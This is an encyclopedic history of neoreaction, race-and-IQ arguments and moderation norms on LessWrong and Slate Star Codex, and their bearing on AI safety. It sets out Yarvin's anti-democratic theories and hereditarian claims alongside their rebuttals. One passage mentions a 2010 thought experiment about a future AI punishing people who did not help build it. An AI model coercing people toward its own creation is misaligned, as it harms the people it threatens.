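# Neoreaction, race-and-IQ debate and culture-war discussion on rationalist forums, and the effect on AI safety

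## The forums, the ideas in dispute and the rules of discussion

The rationalist community is a movement of people who try to reason better, drawing on probability theory and research into common errors in thinking. Many of its members believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. The movement formed around the websites LessWrong (opened in 2009) and Slate Star Codex (2013), and around meetups, shared houses and nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Much of the early field of AI safety, the research that aims to keep powerful AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, came from the movement.

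People on the same websites also argued at length about neoreaction, which holds that democracy should give way to government by something like a chief executive, and about the claim that genes explain part of the gap in average IQ scores between racial groups. Both were far outside the political mainstream. Few participants called themselves neoreactionaries, and the founders of both sites publicly rejected neoreaction, but the community's rules required people to answer such arguments instead of removing them. Critics say those rules made harmful ideas respectable, while defenders say open argument is how a community finds out which ideas are wrong. The dispute has since extended to AI safety's reputation, funders and choice of allies.

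### LessWrong and Slate Star Codex

LessWrong is a community blog and forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer. In 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to a group blog, Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky published most of a series of about 700 posts known as the Sequences. The posts teach readers to treat beliefs as degrees of confidence and to raise or lower that confidence as evidence comes in. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used them to start LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. A quarter of the 1,636 LessWrong readers surveyed in 2013 had found the site through Yudkowsky's long work of Harry Potter fan fiction.

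According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, activity on the site peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 page views a day, and was lowest in 2016 and 2017. Around 2013 many core members stopped posting. Some had moved to the Bay Area and met in person instead, and some wanted their own blogs, where they would not have to ask whether a subject was within LessWrong's bounds. This mattered for political discussion because LessWrong's custom of avoiding party politics did not apply to personal blogs. According to LessWrong's short account of its own past, a team under Oliver Habryka took over the site in 2017, after some users had declared it dead.

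Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose full name is Scott Alexander Siskind, was the most widely read of the departing writers. He launched Slate Star Codex (SSC) in February 2013. In June 2020 he took the blog offline because, by his account, a *New York Times* reporter intended to print his full name. He started again in January 2021 under the title Astral Codex Ten (ACX). Alexander's *What is Astral Codex Ten?* traces the blog to the rationalist community and lists its usual subjects as reasoning, science, psychiatry, medicine, ethics, genetics, AI, economics and politics. Many readers came for the psychiatry or the book reviews and were not particularly interested in the disputes that later made the blog notorious. Readers talked in the comments under each post and on r/slatestarcodex, a Reddit forum that one of them set up.

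LessWrong users are, on the whole, not right-wing. In a 2023 survey of 558 of them, the most common political labels were liberal (32%), libertarian (25%) and social democratic (22%). Three quarters were cisgender men, and 1% were Black. The survey was voluntary, so the figures best describe the more committed users.

### Why AI safety is involved

Yudkowsky taught rationality because he wanted to advance AI safety. Around 2001 he ran a mailing list on the future of technology and grew frustrated with how its members reasoned. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. He then worked on AI safety directly and made less progress than he wanted. According to LessWrong's history, he turned to teaching the thinking skills that AI safety research needed, hoping that a lasting community would keep producing new researchers and free him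 to return to the research himself. LessWrong's lead moderator confirms this motive in a footnote to his guide for new users, and adds that in 2009 people needed some willingness to entertain strange ideas to see AI as powerful and dangerous.

The community prized tolerance for odd conclusions partly because most people then thought its own central belief was absurd.

The organisations also overlapped. Yudkowsky helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, in 2000, nine years before LessWrong opened, although an old About page on the site describes the institute as a spin-off of the community. The page also describes effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and funds much AI safety work, as a spin-off. That is too strong as well, but many people moved between the two communities. In a 2014 survey of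 effective altruists, 31% had first heard of EA through LessWrong, a share that fell to 8.2% by 2020.

The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure now runs LessWrong and owns Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure* says its purpose is to help safeguard humanity's long-term future, and credits it with the rebuilt LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. The moderators say their main motive for maintaining LessWrong is to make powerful AI turn out well. Alexander is also involved in the field, having co-written *AI 2027*, a widely discussed 2025 forecast of how AI might develop, with the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. So a complaint about what the forums tolerate is usually also a complaint about people and institutions that work on AI safety.

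### Neoreaction, hereditarianism and the culture war

Neoreaction (NRx), which its followers also call the Dark Enlightenment, is an anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian movement. It grew out of *Unqualified Reservations*, a blog that the American software developer Curtis Yarvin wrote from 2007 to 2014 under the name Mencius Moldbug. The British philosopher Nick Land coined the phrase "Dark Enlightenment" and combined Yarvin's ideas with his own enthusiasm for runaway technological change.

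Yarvin came to these ideas from libertarianism, and his case against democracy starts there. He argues that when many groups share power, each enlarges the state to reward its supporters, so the state grows without limit. In his view, a ruler whose power nobody contests does not need to reward supporters and can keep the state small. Yarvin concludes that freedom is safer under a strong ruler than under an electorate, but most libertarians disagree.

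Yarvin proposes a system he calls neocameralism, after the administrative doctrine of eighteenth-century Prussia. Each state would be a joint-stock corporation that owns its territory. Its shareholders would choose an executive with total authority, whom they could dismiss. Residents would have no vote, but they would have the right to leave for a competing state. In theory, the fear of losing customers would deter each government from mistreating its residents.

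Yarvin explains why so few people agree with him by pointing to "the Cathedral", his name for the universities and the mainstream press together. In his account, professors and journalists share progressive beliefs without any central coordination and pass them on to the public much as a church passes on doctrine. He believes this gives them the real power in the United States, whoever wins elections, so he sees no point in gradual reform and wants a complete "reboot" of the government. Critics call his programme fascist, which he disputes.

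Hereditarianism is the claim that genes explain a substantial part of the average differences in IQ scores between racial groups. This goes well beyond the finding that genes explain part of the differences between individuals. Its online supporters call their position human biodiversity (HBD), which critics regard as a euphemism for scientific racism. A person can hold either neoreaction or hereditarianism without the other, but the two views often occur together, and Yarvin has argued that white people have inherently higher IQs than Black people.

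The "culture war" is the ongoing political conflict over identity and values. Slate Star Codex's *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019) lists Trump, gender, race and the communist and fascist "menace" as typical topics.

### The open-discussion norms

Rationalists never adopted one code. What people call the community's open-discussion norms is a set of habits that users taught one another, along with a few written rules on each site. Four of them matter most, and a single invented comment is enough to show how they work:

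> Voters are ignorant and always will be. Singapore got rich because nobody there has to ask them. Only a coward would deny it.

Charity means reading a statement in the sense that makes its author look least foolish. Philosophers have long had a principle of that name, which tells a listener not to take a speaker for absurd without evidence. Alexander summed up the ethos of Slate Star Codex as "charity over absurdity". He reasoned that if a belief looks too stupid for anyone to hold, the reader has more likely misunderstood it. If a writer says that Singapore has no elections, an uncharitable reader could point out that it does and consider the argument won. A charitable reader supposes that the writer is thinking of the single party that has governed there since 1959, and asks if that is the point. The norm was meant to keep people discussing their actual disagreement, and to keep them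 from dismissing opponents unheard for the pleasure of it.

LessWrong defines steelmanning as building the strongest possible version of a view, the opposite of attacking a straw man. It goes further than charity, because the stronger version may be one that the original writer never thought of and would not accept. A steelman of the comment would drop the sneer and begin with incentives, arguing that one vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen gains little by studying policy, whereas a ruler who expects thirty years in office will live with the results of bad decisions. A supporter of democracy then has to answer that argument, perhaps by pointing out that such a ruler can also jail whoever reports the bad results. The aim was to learn whether a conclusion is true, and defeating the worst argument for it does not show that. A LessWrong user wrote in *Dangers of steelmanning /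 principle of charity* that most people on the site seemed to consider steelmanning and charity very good rationalist virtues. The user had begun to worry about exceptions, and took an example from the replies to Alexander's 2013 essay against neoreaction.

Rationalists also try to judge a claim apart from its speaker and its consequences. The invented comment's author may admire Yarvin, and autocrats might be pleased if more people believed the comment, but under this norm neither fact counts as evidence about whether voters are ignorant or why Singapore grew rich. The norm was meant to stop people from believing what is convenient or popular, and the guide to LessWrong describes the ideal member as someone unafraid of weird conclusions when the arguments for them seem valid. The site's software supports this habit by letting readers vote separately on whether they want to see more comments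 like this one and whether they agree with it. A user can therefore reward the author for a good argument and still mark the conclusion as wrong.

The norm has had limits from early on. In July 2010 a user posted a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help build it. Yudkowsky thought the idea itself could harm readers, so he deleted the post and banned the subject for five years.

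The last norm concerns moderators, who are supposed to police manners and leave conclusions alone. Alexander's version asks of every comment whether it is true, whether it is necessary and whether it is kind, and lets it stand if it passes two of the three tests. He wrote it in 2014, according to Progress Forum's *The comment policy is Victorian Sufi Buddha Lite*, a repost by a site that wanted the same rule, and he carried it over to his second blog. Astral Codex Ten's *Comments / Register Of Bans* spells out how the tests combine:

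- A controversial or speculative comment cannot count on being true, so it must be kind and necessary.
- An angry or sarcastic comment must be true and necessary.
- A comment off the main subject must be true and kind.

The invented comment is controversial, so under the rule it must be kind, and "only a coward" is unkind. A moderator who followed the rule would warn the writer about the third sentence and let the attack on democracy stand. Alexander wrote that he would try to err on the side of protecting people's right to voice minority opinions. The rule was meant to allow those opinions while keeping threads civil enough for people who disagreed to stay.

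The rules still take content and consequences into account in two ways. For Alexander, a comment is "necessary" if it adds more to the discussion than it is likely to take away by starting a fight. He also reserves the right to ban anyone who keeps saying "very taboo things" without careful phrasing, if the damage to the reputation of the blog and its commenters far outweighs what the discussion could gain, and he suggests private email for such conversations. He alone decides. A commenter on LessWrong's *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* noted that Slate Star Codex openly ran on a "Reign of Terror" policy, meaning the owner's discretion, but praised Alexander for marking every ban and warning in public. The first six bans he recorded at Astral Codex Ten fell on two days in 2021. Five lasted a week or less, and one was indefinite.

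LessWrong's moderators filter more by competence. They read every new user's first post or comment before it appears, expect some grasp of the Sequences, and hold newcomers who write about AI to an especially high standard. They list rejected posts and comments on a public page, without the user's name, so that others can check their decisions.

### Main events

- November 2006: Overcoming Bias begins, with Yudkowsky and Hanson as its main writers.
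- 2007: Yarvin starts *Unqualified Reservations*.
- February 2009: Yudkowsky opens LessWrong.
- 2013: Alexander launches Slate Star Codex in February and later that year publishes "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ", a long rebuttal of neoreaction.
- 2017: Habryka's team takes over LessWrong.
- February 2019: r/slatestarcodex gives up its weekly culture war thread, and a new forum, The Motte, takes it over.
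- June 2020: Alexander takes Slate Star Codex offline.
- January and February 2021: Alexander opens Astral Codex Ten and reveals his real name there, and three weeks later *The New York Times* publishes its article.
- 2022: The Motte leaves Reddit for a site of its own.
- January 2023: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work shaped AI safety, apologises for a racist email from the 1990s.
- June 2024: *The Guardian* reports on the speakers at Manifest, a forecasting conference at Lighthaven.
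- January 2025: Yarvin attends a gala in Washington for Donald Trump's second inauguration.

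## Neoreaction on LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, 2007–2016

Before LessWrong existed, Curtis Yarvin often commented on the group blog Overcoming Bias, where he posted as "Mencius" in 2007 and 2008. He had started his own blog, *Unqualified Reservations*, when Overcoming Bias was a few months old. Readers of related blogs soon noticed the connection. In August 2007, a commenter at Econlib (2007), an economics site, followed a link to Yarvin and wrote that Yudkowsky was clearly very smart but could be arrogant and biased. A LessWrong user later recalled that Yarvin and Yudkowsky had been enemies for about as long as both had been blogging. Robin Hanson, the other main writer at Overcoming Bias, was the one who argued with Yarvin.

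### Yarvin's debate with Hanson

Hanson had his own plan for replacing much of democratic politics, which he called futarchy. Voters and their representatives would choose a measure of national welfare. Traders would then bet on how high that measure would be if a proposed policy passed, and how high if it failed. If the market prices implied higher welfare with the policy than without it, the policy would become law. When Yarvin attacked futarchy in a 7,400-word post in 2009, neither man was defending the existing system.

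In *Reply to Moldbug*, Hanson called Yarvin's post confused and rambling, but answered it because Yarvin seemed to have "passion and potential". Yarvin accepted ordinary prediction markets, in which people bet on an event they do not control, but thought that markets that settle a decision would give bad forecasts, because accuracy would require experts to have far more money than fools. Hanson replied that the fools' errors may largely cancel out, so a market can be accurate with fewer experts.

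Hanson and Yarvin debated in person in January 2010. In *The Hanson-Moldbug debate*, Yarvin, writing as Moldbug (2010), called it his first public appearance since a school quiz programme in the 1980s and said he had decided to be extremely blunt and simple. His main objection was that people could manipulate the market. Manipulation is profitable whenever someone gains more from the market reaching a certain decision than they lose on the bets needed to push the price that far. A shipbuilder who stood to earn $100 million from a new fleet would accept losing $30 million on bad bets to get it ordered.

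Hanson usually answers that when a manipulator moves a price away from the truth, better-informed traders can profit by betting the other way, which pushes the price back. According to Yarvin, Hanson supported this with a theoretical model in which Y is infinite, experiments on undergraduates, and real markets in which manipulators had failed. Yarvin replied that none of this proved that Y is greater than X in every market. He wanted government to meet the standard of aircraft safety, with two or three independent proofs.

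In *My Moldbug Debate*, Hanson described proposing that companies first try markets on whether firing the chief executive would raise the share price, and rely on them more as the markets built up a good record. Yarvin would not accept such a record as evidence, and he did not think data from any organisation smaller than a nation were relevant. Hanson complained that Yarvin held his own proposal to no comparable standard. By Hanson's account, no data collected in the last century could test Yarvin's belief in single rulers with complete discretion over city-sized states, and anyone who wanted the evidence had to read dozens of books and get a feel for it.

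Hanson seems to have been right about the burden of proof. One of his readers offered Monaco and Singapore as evidence for Yarvin's system, but two small states chosen for their success are a poor test. The same reader correctly noted that the weakness of Yarvin's plan did not make futarchy any less vulnerable to manipulation.

Hanson's readers now knew that a professional economist had thought Yarvin worth debating. In 2012 a LessWrong user asked why Yarvin was so popular on the site. Others answered that he was not, and that people had heard of him partly because Hanson had linked to and debated him.

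### Why the custom against politics did not keep it out

LessWrong's custom of avoiding party politics came from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer". He argued that people treat political arguments as soldiers. Once they know which side they are on, they support every argument for it, because criticising one feels like treason. He advised writers to avoid contemporary politics when teaching a lesson about reasoning. If the point was inherently political, he suggested writing about Louis XVI and the French Revolution.

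That advice discouraged arguments about the next American election, but people could still ask whether France should have kept its monarchy. Neoreaction also had no party, no candidates and hardly any voters, so LessWrong users could discuss it without feeling they were taking part in ordinary politics.

In late 2014, a LessWrong user called Capla opened a long thread titled *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?* Another user, Toggle, wrote there that neoreaction was "catnip" for the site, whatever its merits. Toggle argued that most communities could not have held the debate at all, so holding it reminded LessWrong's users of what made their own community unusual. Toggle also thought that the subject had enough history behind it to reward study, and that it was political without repeating the debates people saw on television. Toggle found all this worrying and promised to post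 no more than one comment a month about neoreaction.

Another commenter thought that the site's ideas prepared people for neoreaction. Users learned on LessWrong that the universe has no tendency towards justice, and that biology can limit people in ways they did not choose. They also learned to see institutions as systems that optimise for something, perhaps not what their founders intended, and the commenter thought this made it easy to see democracy as a failure of design. Game theory and an interest in taboos also helped. This may explain why neoreactionaries found the site's vocabulary so useful. But most users learned the same ideas and remained liberals, libertarians or socialists, so the ideas explain little about who became a neoreactionary.

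Yarvin's prose was an obstacle, and several users complained that they could not find his point among so many words. Others did the work for them. Konkvistador, one of the few users whom others remembered as vocal admirers of Yarvin, wrote short summaries of his ideas. In the 2012 discussion another user, who was not a follower, reduced the theory of the Cathedral to a few steps:

1. People sincerely tend to believe that whatever gives them more power is best for everyone.
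2. In a democracy power belongs to the voters, who take their opinions from schools and the media.
3. Politics therefore drifts towards whatever gives schools and the media more power, and this direction is what people call the left.
4. Nobody can stop the drift without ending democracy.

Many readers found Yarvin's ideas clearer in the summaries than in the originals. This helped his admirers, but it also let critics test his theory. One user answered that American courts had begun to rule in favour of civil rights in cases from 1917 and 1938, decades before the events on which Yarvin's story relied. The same user pointed to the conservative legal movement, which had built its own base in the universities and then put judges on the bench who reversed liberal precedents. That should not have happened if professors always push a country to the left.

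### More Right and Yudkowsky's rejection

Michael Anissimov had worked for Yudkowsky's AI safety nonprofit, MIRI, when it was called the Singularity Institute. In 2013 he and some friends founded More Right, a neoreactionary blog whose name was a pun on LessWrong. Anissimov preferred something close to a feudal monarchy, whereas Yarvin wanted the state to be a corporation. More Right mattered to LessWrong mainly because its name and Anissimov's former job gave outsiders a simple reason to link the two movements.

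After a technology news site wrote about neoreaction in November 2013, Yudkowsky replied publicly that More Right was not an acknowledged offshoot of LessWrong and that LessWrong did not link to it. He described his site as explicitly in favour of the Enlightenment. He also said that he tried not to dismiss ideas because they were unpopular, but had found Scott Alexander's rebuttal of neoreaction convincing and had not investigated further.

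He did not ban neoreactionaries from LessWrong, but some left anyway. A sympathiser later wrote that they left because the site was a poor place to discuss anything politically incorrect. So although the custom against politics had failed to keep neoreaction out of LessWrong, it may have kept it fairly small there.

### The 2014 thread and Alexander's feedback loop

Capla, who was not a neoreactionary, had learned from a site survey that some LessWrong users were. In the post, Capla asked what had persuaded them and promised to take compelling evidence seriously. It drew 621 comments, although according to Capla, only slightly more than half of its votes were positive. Toggle noticed that comments beginning "I am not a neoreactionary, but..." seemed to outnumber those by neoreactionaries.

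Alexander wished that Capla had asked somewhere else. He described what he called the "Circle of Life":

1. Somebody associates LessWrong with neoreaction, although, by Alexander's estimate, the site has about ten neoreactionaries.
2. People who are curious about neoreaction therefore bring their questions to LessWrong.
3. The discussions attract attention, so more people make the association.
4. More people come to ask and argue, which strengthens the association again.
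5. In the end everybody is certain that the site is full of neoreactionaries, and people who want to hurt it can publicise it as a racist website.

This loop can continue without anyone being converted. Curious people and critics can keep it going without help from neoreactionaries, and a long rebuttal adds to it as much as a defence does. Capla's post is an example of the second step.

Alexander had no data, but other users reported experiences that fit what he said. One newcomer had first found LessWrong on a map of neoreactionary websites, and the user who replied had heard the site described that way before. A commenter in the 2014 thread had encountered neoreaction almost nowhere except on LessWrong, and thought the site gave a false impression that neoreaction mattered to anyone outside it.

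The voting system probably made the impression stronger. One participant had upvoted a neoreactionary's account for its clarity while disagreeing with the politics, and suspected that outsiders would take such votes for support. In 2014 LessWrong had only one kind of vote, so a high score could mean that readers agreed with the views or that they valued the explanation. LessWrong has since added a separate vote on agreement, which removes that ambiguity.

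Some users objected to Alexander's advice. Capla thought it backwards to limit what a community discusses to protect its reputation, because people valued LessWrong for exploring what they could not explore elsewhere. Another user wanted the site to dismiss neoreaction the way it would dismiss creationism. Someone replied that people had refuted creationism long before LessWrong opened but still needed to refute neoreaction. The same person argued that because neoreactionaries already used LessWrong's jargon, outsiders would connect the two anyway, and it was better for them to find criticism when they looked.

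Alexander suggested moving the discussion to Nick Land's blog or to the open threads on Slate Star Codex, on the grounds that he was already too tarnished by the association to escape it. This may have spared LessWrong some attention, but it made his blog the obvious place for the discussion to continue, and for journalists to look when they later wrote about the connection.

### The mass-downvoting case

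The most disruptive political conflict on LessWrong in those years was over votes. In 2014, each upvote on a comment added a point to its author's score, or "karma", and each downvote took one away. Users could cast up to four downvotes for each point of karma they had.

In June 2014 the moderator Kaj_Sotala, in *[meta] Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?*, asked the site's users for advice and published a message from a developer at Trike, the company that maintained the software. The developer had checked a complaint and found that one user had downvoted more than half of everything another user had written, which came to hundreds of votes. The victim's next most frequent downvoter had cast 15. The developer listed possible responses, from asking for an explanation to a ban, and left the choice to the moderators. Kaj_Sotala did not feel entitled to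 make it, because he had been told to use his powers against spam when he received them, and nobody had ever discussed another policy.

Other users then described the same treatment. One had lost about ten points a day for months, until the unknown voter reached their oldest comment. This user believed the voter was a well-known member who targeted people with a certain view, and was more than 80% confident that the downvotes had driven at least a few people away. The limit on downvotes offered little protection. One commenter calculated that someone who earned ten points a month would have 120 after a year, enough to cast 480 downvotes, all at one person. Some participants saw no abuse in this and thought people should be free to spend their votes as they wished. One of them proposed instead limiting the downvotes a user could cast at any one person.

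On 3 July 2014 LessWrong's moderators banned Eugine_Nier, a prolific user with far-right views, because of his voting rather than his opinions. More polite users with similar politics had received plenty of upvotes. In early 2016 a moderator wrote that the site banned fewer than one account a year on average, not counting spammers.

After the ban, he returned as Azathoth123 and argued with a critic of neoreaction in the 2014 thread. He later came back as Voiceofra and The_Lion. He also seems to have used extra accounts to raise his own scores, since upvotes, unlike downvotes, required no karma. In late 2016 the administrators temporarily disabled all downvoting while they looked for a better way to detect such accounts.

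The case showed that the open-discussion norms did not cover voting. Users were expected to answer arguments they disliked, and moderators to police manners, but the moderators had not considered that votes could be rude. An anonymous voter could therefore punish people for their conclusions without giving a reason. Because most comments attracted few votes, one persistent person could do a lot of damage. The moderator who wrote in 2016 recalled that political discussions had begun to end the same way, with someone reporting that they had disagreed with Eugine the day before and had since lost hundreds of points. By this account, Eugine, a right-wing user, did more than most people to make politics unwelcome on LessWrong.

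### How many neoreactionaries there were

Alexander ran the site's early surveys. The 2012 survey had 1,195 respondents and asked about politics three times. The main question offered liberal, libertarian, socialist, conservative and communist, so neoreactionaries had no obvious option. A second question added "reactionary", and a third produced a longer list of labels, including "Moldbuggian". Four years later a different organiser surveyed the wider "diaspora" of readers who had moved to other blogs and forums. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports the results and includes "neoreactionary" in a table of 14 political groups.

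| Survey and question | Label | People | Share of those with a listed answer | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, second question | Reactionary | 30 | 3.2% of 939 | 2.5% of 1,195 |
| 2012, third question | Moldbuggian | 19 | not available | 1.6% of 1,195 |
| 2016, list of 14 groups | Neoreactionary | 28 | 1.8% of 1,515 | 0.9% of 3,060 |

People arguing that the group was small have often cited the figure of 28 out of 3,060, or 0.9%. That figure counts everyone who skipped the question as a no. Among people whose affiliation appears in the table, the share was twice as large. The 2012 survey has the same problem, with 30 people making up 2.5% of all respondents and about 3% of those who chose an option.

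The wording also affects the figures, because LessWrong's lists made people choose one label. In *SSC Survey*, Alexander asked readers of his blog which political description they most identified with, and separately asked "Do you identify as a neoreactionary?" A libertarian who admired Yarvin could answer yes to the second question and still pick "libertarian" in the first. LessWrong's figures don't count such people as neoreactionaries, and Toggle's remark about comments beginning "I am not a neoreactionary, but..." suggests there were quite a few.

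Readers of the site may also have met neoreactionaries more often than the percentages imply. In 2012 only about 620 respondents had ever posted or commented, and reactionaries made up at most about 5% of them, if all 30 had done so. Even so, progressives outnumbered reactionaries by 14 to one in the second question, and the 29 futarchists outnumbered Moldbuggians in the third.

The apparent fall between 2012 and 2016 is hard to interpret because the later survey reached a broader group, the labels had changed, and some neoreactionaries had left for their own sites. It seems safe to say that neoreactionaries were a small minority throughout, and that no survey shows the group growing.

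### Alexander's two essays

Slate Star Codex had no downvotes, and by 2014 neoreactionaries were a visible part of its comment section. One participant in Kaj_Sotala's thread accused them of using Twitter to summon one another whenever someone criticised them, but could not find the messages again. Others thought neoreactionaries came because Alexander was one of the few fairly well-known writers outside the movement who would talk to them without dismissing them as cranks.

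He had also written the best-known introduction to their ideas, "Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell", which he published in March 2013, a month after he launched the blog. In it he made the case for neoreaction as persuasively as he could. His rebuttal, *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, followed on 20 October. There he worried that he had done "too good a job of steelmanning" in the first essay. He had chosen arguments he found strong, some of which he thought correct, but they were not always the ones that neoreactionaries believed or cared about most. Alexander therefore took the rebuttal's targets mainly from what Yarvin and Anissimov had written, and did not answer the first essay point by point.

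Crime was central to the case Yarvin and Anissimov made. In its strongest form, the argument starts from the idea that a government's first job is to keep people safe. The aristocratic government of Victorian England appeared to do this very well. Yarvin liked to quote a British text from the 1870s, according to which a man of ordinary strength could walk through London or along a country road at any hour without thinking of danger. Anissimov added a chart in which indictable offences in Britain rose steeply during the twentieth century, as progressive ideas gained ground. If the text and the chart are both right, people gave up a great deal of safety as democracy advanced. Yarvin concluded that security should come before liberty, because private criminals threaten a person's freedom far more than the police do.

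Alexander began by arguing that neoreactionaries need to show a long decline across many countries, not just a bad decade in one, because they blame a worldwide movement that goes back at least to the French Revolution.

Alexander then rejected the measure because the number of recorded offences rises when there are more police to record them. It also changes with the law. Recorded larceny in Britain fell by two thirds in 1855 because Parliament had raised the minimum value of goods that counted, and total recorded offences rise when the state makes more things illegal, such as smoking marijuana. He preferred to count killings, since the police record nearly all of them and the definition hardly changes.

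The homicide rate in Victorian England was usually about 1.5 per 100,000 people a year. It reached 2 only once, in 1865, and by the end of the 1880s it was rarely above 1. When Alexander wrote, the British rate was 1.2, so by this measure crime had not exploded.

The Victorians did not feel especially safe either. Newspapers spread panics about "garrotting", a form of violent street robbery, in 1856 and 1862. A member of Parliament was attacked and robbed in London in July 1862, and the next year Parliament passed a law in response to the panic. Alexander noted that 89% of American men told Gallup pollsters they felt safe walking alone at night where they lived, so he did not find it surprising that Yarvin could find one Victorian who felt safe too.

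This refutes the claim that Victorian England had almost abolished crime. It is weaker evidence that modern Britain is safer, because the modern rate of 1.2 is below the mid-Victorian rate but slightly above that of the late 1880s. Doctors also now save many victims who would have died in 1870, so the same number of killings could reflect more violence today. Alexander answered that objection for recent American figures by pointing out that aggravated assaults had fallen by more than half in twenty years, but he did not address it for the Victorian comparison.

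In March 2014 Alexander added a note at the top of the essay saying that he no longer endorsed every statement in it. He singled out the first part, which includes the passage on crime, as weaker than it should be. He also accepted the complaint that he had treated all neoreactionaries as if they agreed with Anissimov. Anissimov, in turn, corrected a chart of government debt he had published after Alexander pointed out that it ignored inflation and economic growth.

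Several readers said that reading both essays, as Alexander had hoped people would, had steered them away from neoreaction. The most prominent was Yudkowsky, who said he found the rebuttal convincing and looked no further. Another LessWrong user recommended both essays to a newcomer, saying that the first explained the ideas better than the original sources did and the second showed that the ideas did not match the facts.

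Some people will have read only the first post. It was on a growing blog for more than seven months before the long rebuttal appeared, and it was easier to read than anything by Yarvin. It could have recruited people in that time, but there is little direct testimony that it did. Two users who explained their sympathies in *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?* gave other reasons. One had grown up in Massachusetts and become a conservative out of disgust with the local Democrats. The other had been interested for years in how groups treat certain ideas as sacred, and found neoreactionary blogs friendly to the subject.

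It is harder to rule out that some readers grew more sympathetic to neoreactionary ideas without becoming neoreactionaries. One LessWrong user who had read Yarvin did not become a neoreactionary but came to believe that undemocratic systems "can make sense". A reader of Alexander's first essay could easily have shifted in the same small way, and no survey would have recorded it.

This kind of testimony is also skewed, because people whom the rebuttal convinced stayed on LessWrong and said so, while converts to neoreaction tended to move to other sites. The pair's overall effect can't be determined without data on those who left, but among LessWrong users it probably discouraged more people than it attracted.

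### Politics on LessWrong after the relaunch

Oliver Habryka's team rebuilt LessWrong in 2017 and 2018 and turned the site's old custom about politics into a rule about where posts appear. Users may write about politics on their personal blogs within the site, but moderators generally keep current political disputes off the front page, where most visitors look first. For the front page, they favour posts that will still be useful in some years and that try to explain rather than persuade. An abstract essay on monarchy fits this rule more easily than a post about the next election, much as it fit the old custom more easily in 2007.

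The moderators also became more willing to act. In 2014 Kaj_Sotala felt unable to ban a user for hundreds of hostile votes without asking everyone first. A head moderator of the new site has since defended a firmer approach by quoting Yudkowsky's old warning that rationalist communities have died because they trusted their moderators too little.

Later surveys have been much smaller than the one in 2016, and the next attempt drew about 300 responses. In the 2023 survey, most people again chose liberal, libertarian or social democratic labels. If neoreactionaries were as common in that survey as in 2016, about ten of them took part.

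## The race-and-IQ debate on the blogs

Very few people on the forums supported monarchy, but many were interested in intelligence. Rationalists study how people reason, and many of them expect machines to outthink people before long, so they had reasons to read about IQ that were unrelated to race. IQ came up when they discussed schools or who would lose work to automation. Anyone who read enough about IQ and genetics came across hereditarians, who were eager to answer questions that many academics avoided. The taboo made the subject more appealing, because rationalists were slow to treat a conclusion's bad reputation as evidence against it.

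Most of the arguing took place in comments and on Reddit. A hostile blogger collected Alexander's remarks on race in *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), and admitted missing them for a long time because they rarely appeared in the essays. But in one essay Alexander called a genetic theory of the high average IQ of Ashkenazi Jews "really compelling", and in 2017 he linked to an article about a "hereditarian left" and wrote that the label was about as close as he would get to a useful one for himself. The article accepted that genes help to explain why individuals of similar ancestry differ in ability, but denied that this made anyone superior, and its position did not require a view on racial gaps.

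### Limits on the topic

Alexander set his most specific rule on 23 April 2017, when he banned the terms "human biodiversity" and "hbd" from the comments in Slate Star Codex's *OT74* (2017), an open thread for readers. He wanted people to argue for particular claims instead of making sweeping declarations about a whole philosophy, and did not necessarily mean to ban the topic.

He explained that he was "getting very paranoid" about physical and reputational attacks on people over offensive speech, and wanted to protect himself and readers who used their real names. He mentioned Middlebury, the Vermont college where protesters had shouted down Charles Murray that March. Murray co-wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994), the best-known book to suggest that genes contribute to the racial gap in IQ.

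Alexander also said he would delete, without notice, comments that were too inflammatory for what they added to the discussion, especially the first comment under a post, which every visitor would see. He would not ban the commenters, because he did not expect them to guess what would worry him. He advised anyone unsure about a comment to save a copy and post it elsewhere. Readers soon tested the filter, and one reported that "alt-right" still got through.

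One objector compared the ban to discussing the history of life without the word "evolution". The comparison is weak because "human biodiversity" can refer to anything from differences in height to a genetic gap in intelligence, and a claim is easier to check once its author has to say which they mean. Still, the rule departed from the open-discussion norms, since Alexander based it on what outsiders might do rather than whether a comment was true or polite.

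The moderators of r/slatestarcodex instead confined race and other divisive subjects to the weekly culture war thread. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander later explained his rule about "very taboo things" in much the same terms as the 2017 ban. He wrote that society retaliates against people who break its taboos and against any forum that lets them speak.

### How common the belief was

Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, about whether they took part in the culture war thread, and in 2019 he published some of the participants' answers. Among them, 13% were against homosexuality and 7% identified as alt-right. He wrote that less outrageous ideas were "proportionally more popular". These included supporting the fight against racial discrimination while thinking there could be genetic differences between races, though he gave no percentage for people who held this view. He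 also wrote that some of the groups he had listed were in the thread "in droves".

That suggests a figure above 13%, but it is a poor measure of hereditarianism because "could be" includes everyone who thinks the question is open, which is a much weaker view. People who joined a thread about divisive politics were also probably not typical of the blog's readers.

### The 2014 email

In February 2021 Topher Brennan, who had known Alexander slightly online, published an email he said Alexander had sent him on 20 February 2014. Brennan had been criticising rationalists for their relations with neoreactionaries, and Alexander had offered to show him the better parts of neoreactionary thought.

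Alexander's first example was race. "HBD is probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct," he wrote. He linked to a long post about the IQ gap between Black and white Americans, and to another about a survey of intelligence researchers. He then asked Brennan never to tell anyone, and said that otherwise he would probably leave the internet or seek "some sort of horrible revenge".

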